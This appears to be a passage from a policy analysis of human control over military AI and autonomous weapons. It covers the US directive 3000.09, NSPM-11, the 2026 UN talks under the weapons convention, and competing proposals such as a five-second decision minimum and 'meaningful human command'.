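In logistics, forces have plenty of data and can usually correct mistakes, so they can reasonably let software forecast fuel use, schedule repairs or load aircraft. Shortages are the exception, because allocating scarce supplies is part of setting the mission. If there are enough shells for only one of two battalions, whoever allocates them decides which attack goes ahead. Designers should make the software alert a commander when it cannot meet every request, so that the commander sets the army's priorities.

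### What the American directive requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers of these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

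The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A commander might comply by sending a weapon into a chosen area for one hour to attack only radar vehicles, if realistic tests had shown that it could recognise them. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the West Point study, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy in 2023. He told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

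The Pentagon requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them. Some defences against fast attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguities of the policy's 2012 version. The policy's flexible wording allows it to cover both a ship's defensive gun and a drone over a city, but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials have applied it properly.

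NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Whether the Pentagon met the deadline is unclear, so the 2023 text may no longer be current. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people's ability to monitor them and take corrective action. A person on the loop would satisfy that definition. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. It also defines that chain as a "succession of individuals", which excludes machines.

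The directive does not cover decision support. It normally requires two senior reviews for a drone that selects one tank by itself, but neither review for software that proposes 1,000 targets, because a person selects each target from the software's list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

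This would close a gap, since a hurried person may add little to the software's choice. But officials would have to decide which tools to review, because maps and spreadsheets also help people choose targets. They could limit the reviews to software that ranks targets or recommends attacks. Tan (2026) is more cautious, preferring in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* to update the existing definitions.

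### Declarations and the UN talks

The 2023 political declaration on military AI is voluntary and does not reserve any function for people. Its measures for states include training to reduce automation bias. An early version also included human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version does not.

Other official wording is similarly broad. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles refer to appropriate levels of judgment and care, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Both commit governments to some human involvement without specifying which decisions need it.

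The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In September 2026 these states agreed on the basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. At a review conference in Geneva that November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Because the convention works by consensus, a single country can block a decision.

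The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

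The ICRC also pointed out that the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. The Assembly decides by majority, so those states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. However, the treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and the leading military powers could stay out.

### A legal minimum or meaningful human command

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, has proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon can use lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and defences that must react very quickly would be exempt. The group accepts that autonomy helps forces when they must process data, act quickly or keep fighting after communications fail, but it argues that people are least able to catch the software's errors in these conditions.

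A five-second minimum would stop a weapon from firing before anyone could react, but would leave little time to check the target. The West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft in a single clear picture. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still made the wrong decision. A longer minimum would allow better checks, but commanders would need waivers more often.

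The group's other proposal may do more good. It would require a company, before winning a contract, to certify that its system met standards for robustness and oversight, and to list the system's known failures and suitable uses. Patriot crews lacked this kind of information in 2003.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that rules about controlling individual machine actions are too restrictive. They think the usual term, "meaningful human control", assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, which applies mission command to machines. The commander would state the intent, set the acceptable risk and define the outcome, and the machine would work out how to achieve it.

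This approach leaves people with the functions that require human responsibility, but it is less convincing about how they would maintain situational awareness. Under mission command, commanders trust subordinates who are competent and share their understanding of the problem. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines can meet some of these conditions only in certain contexts. Commanders who receive only a machine's reports might not discover that it has misunderstood their intent, so they would need another source of information, such as a separate drone watching the area.

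American plans may require wider autonomy than either proposal. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that faster warfare and enemy advances may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes a possible future. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that in September Hegseth announced a new command to supply autonomous systems across the armed forces.

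The case for wider autonomy is strongest when a weapon loses contact with its operators. If the rules require a five-second window for a human decision, nobody can use it after the link fails, so the weapon would have to turn back unless a commander had waived the requirement. Under meaningful human command, the commander's choice of area, time and kind of target before launch could be enough for the weapon to continue. This seems reasonable for a drone hunting warships on the open sea, but in a town, civilians might gather beside the target after launch, and nobody could call off the attack.
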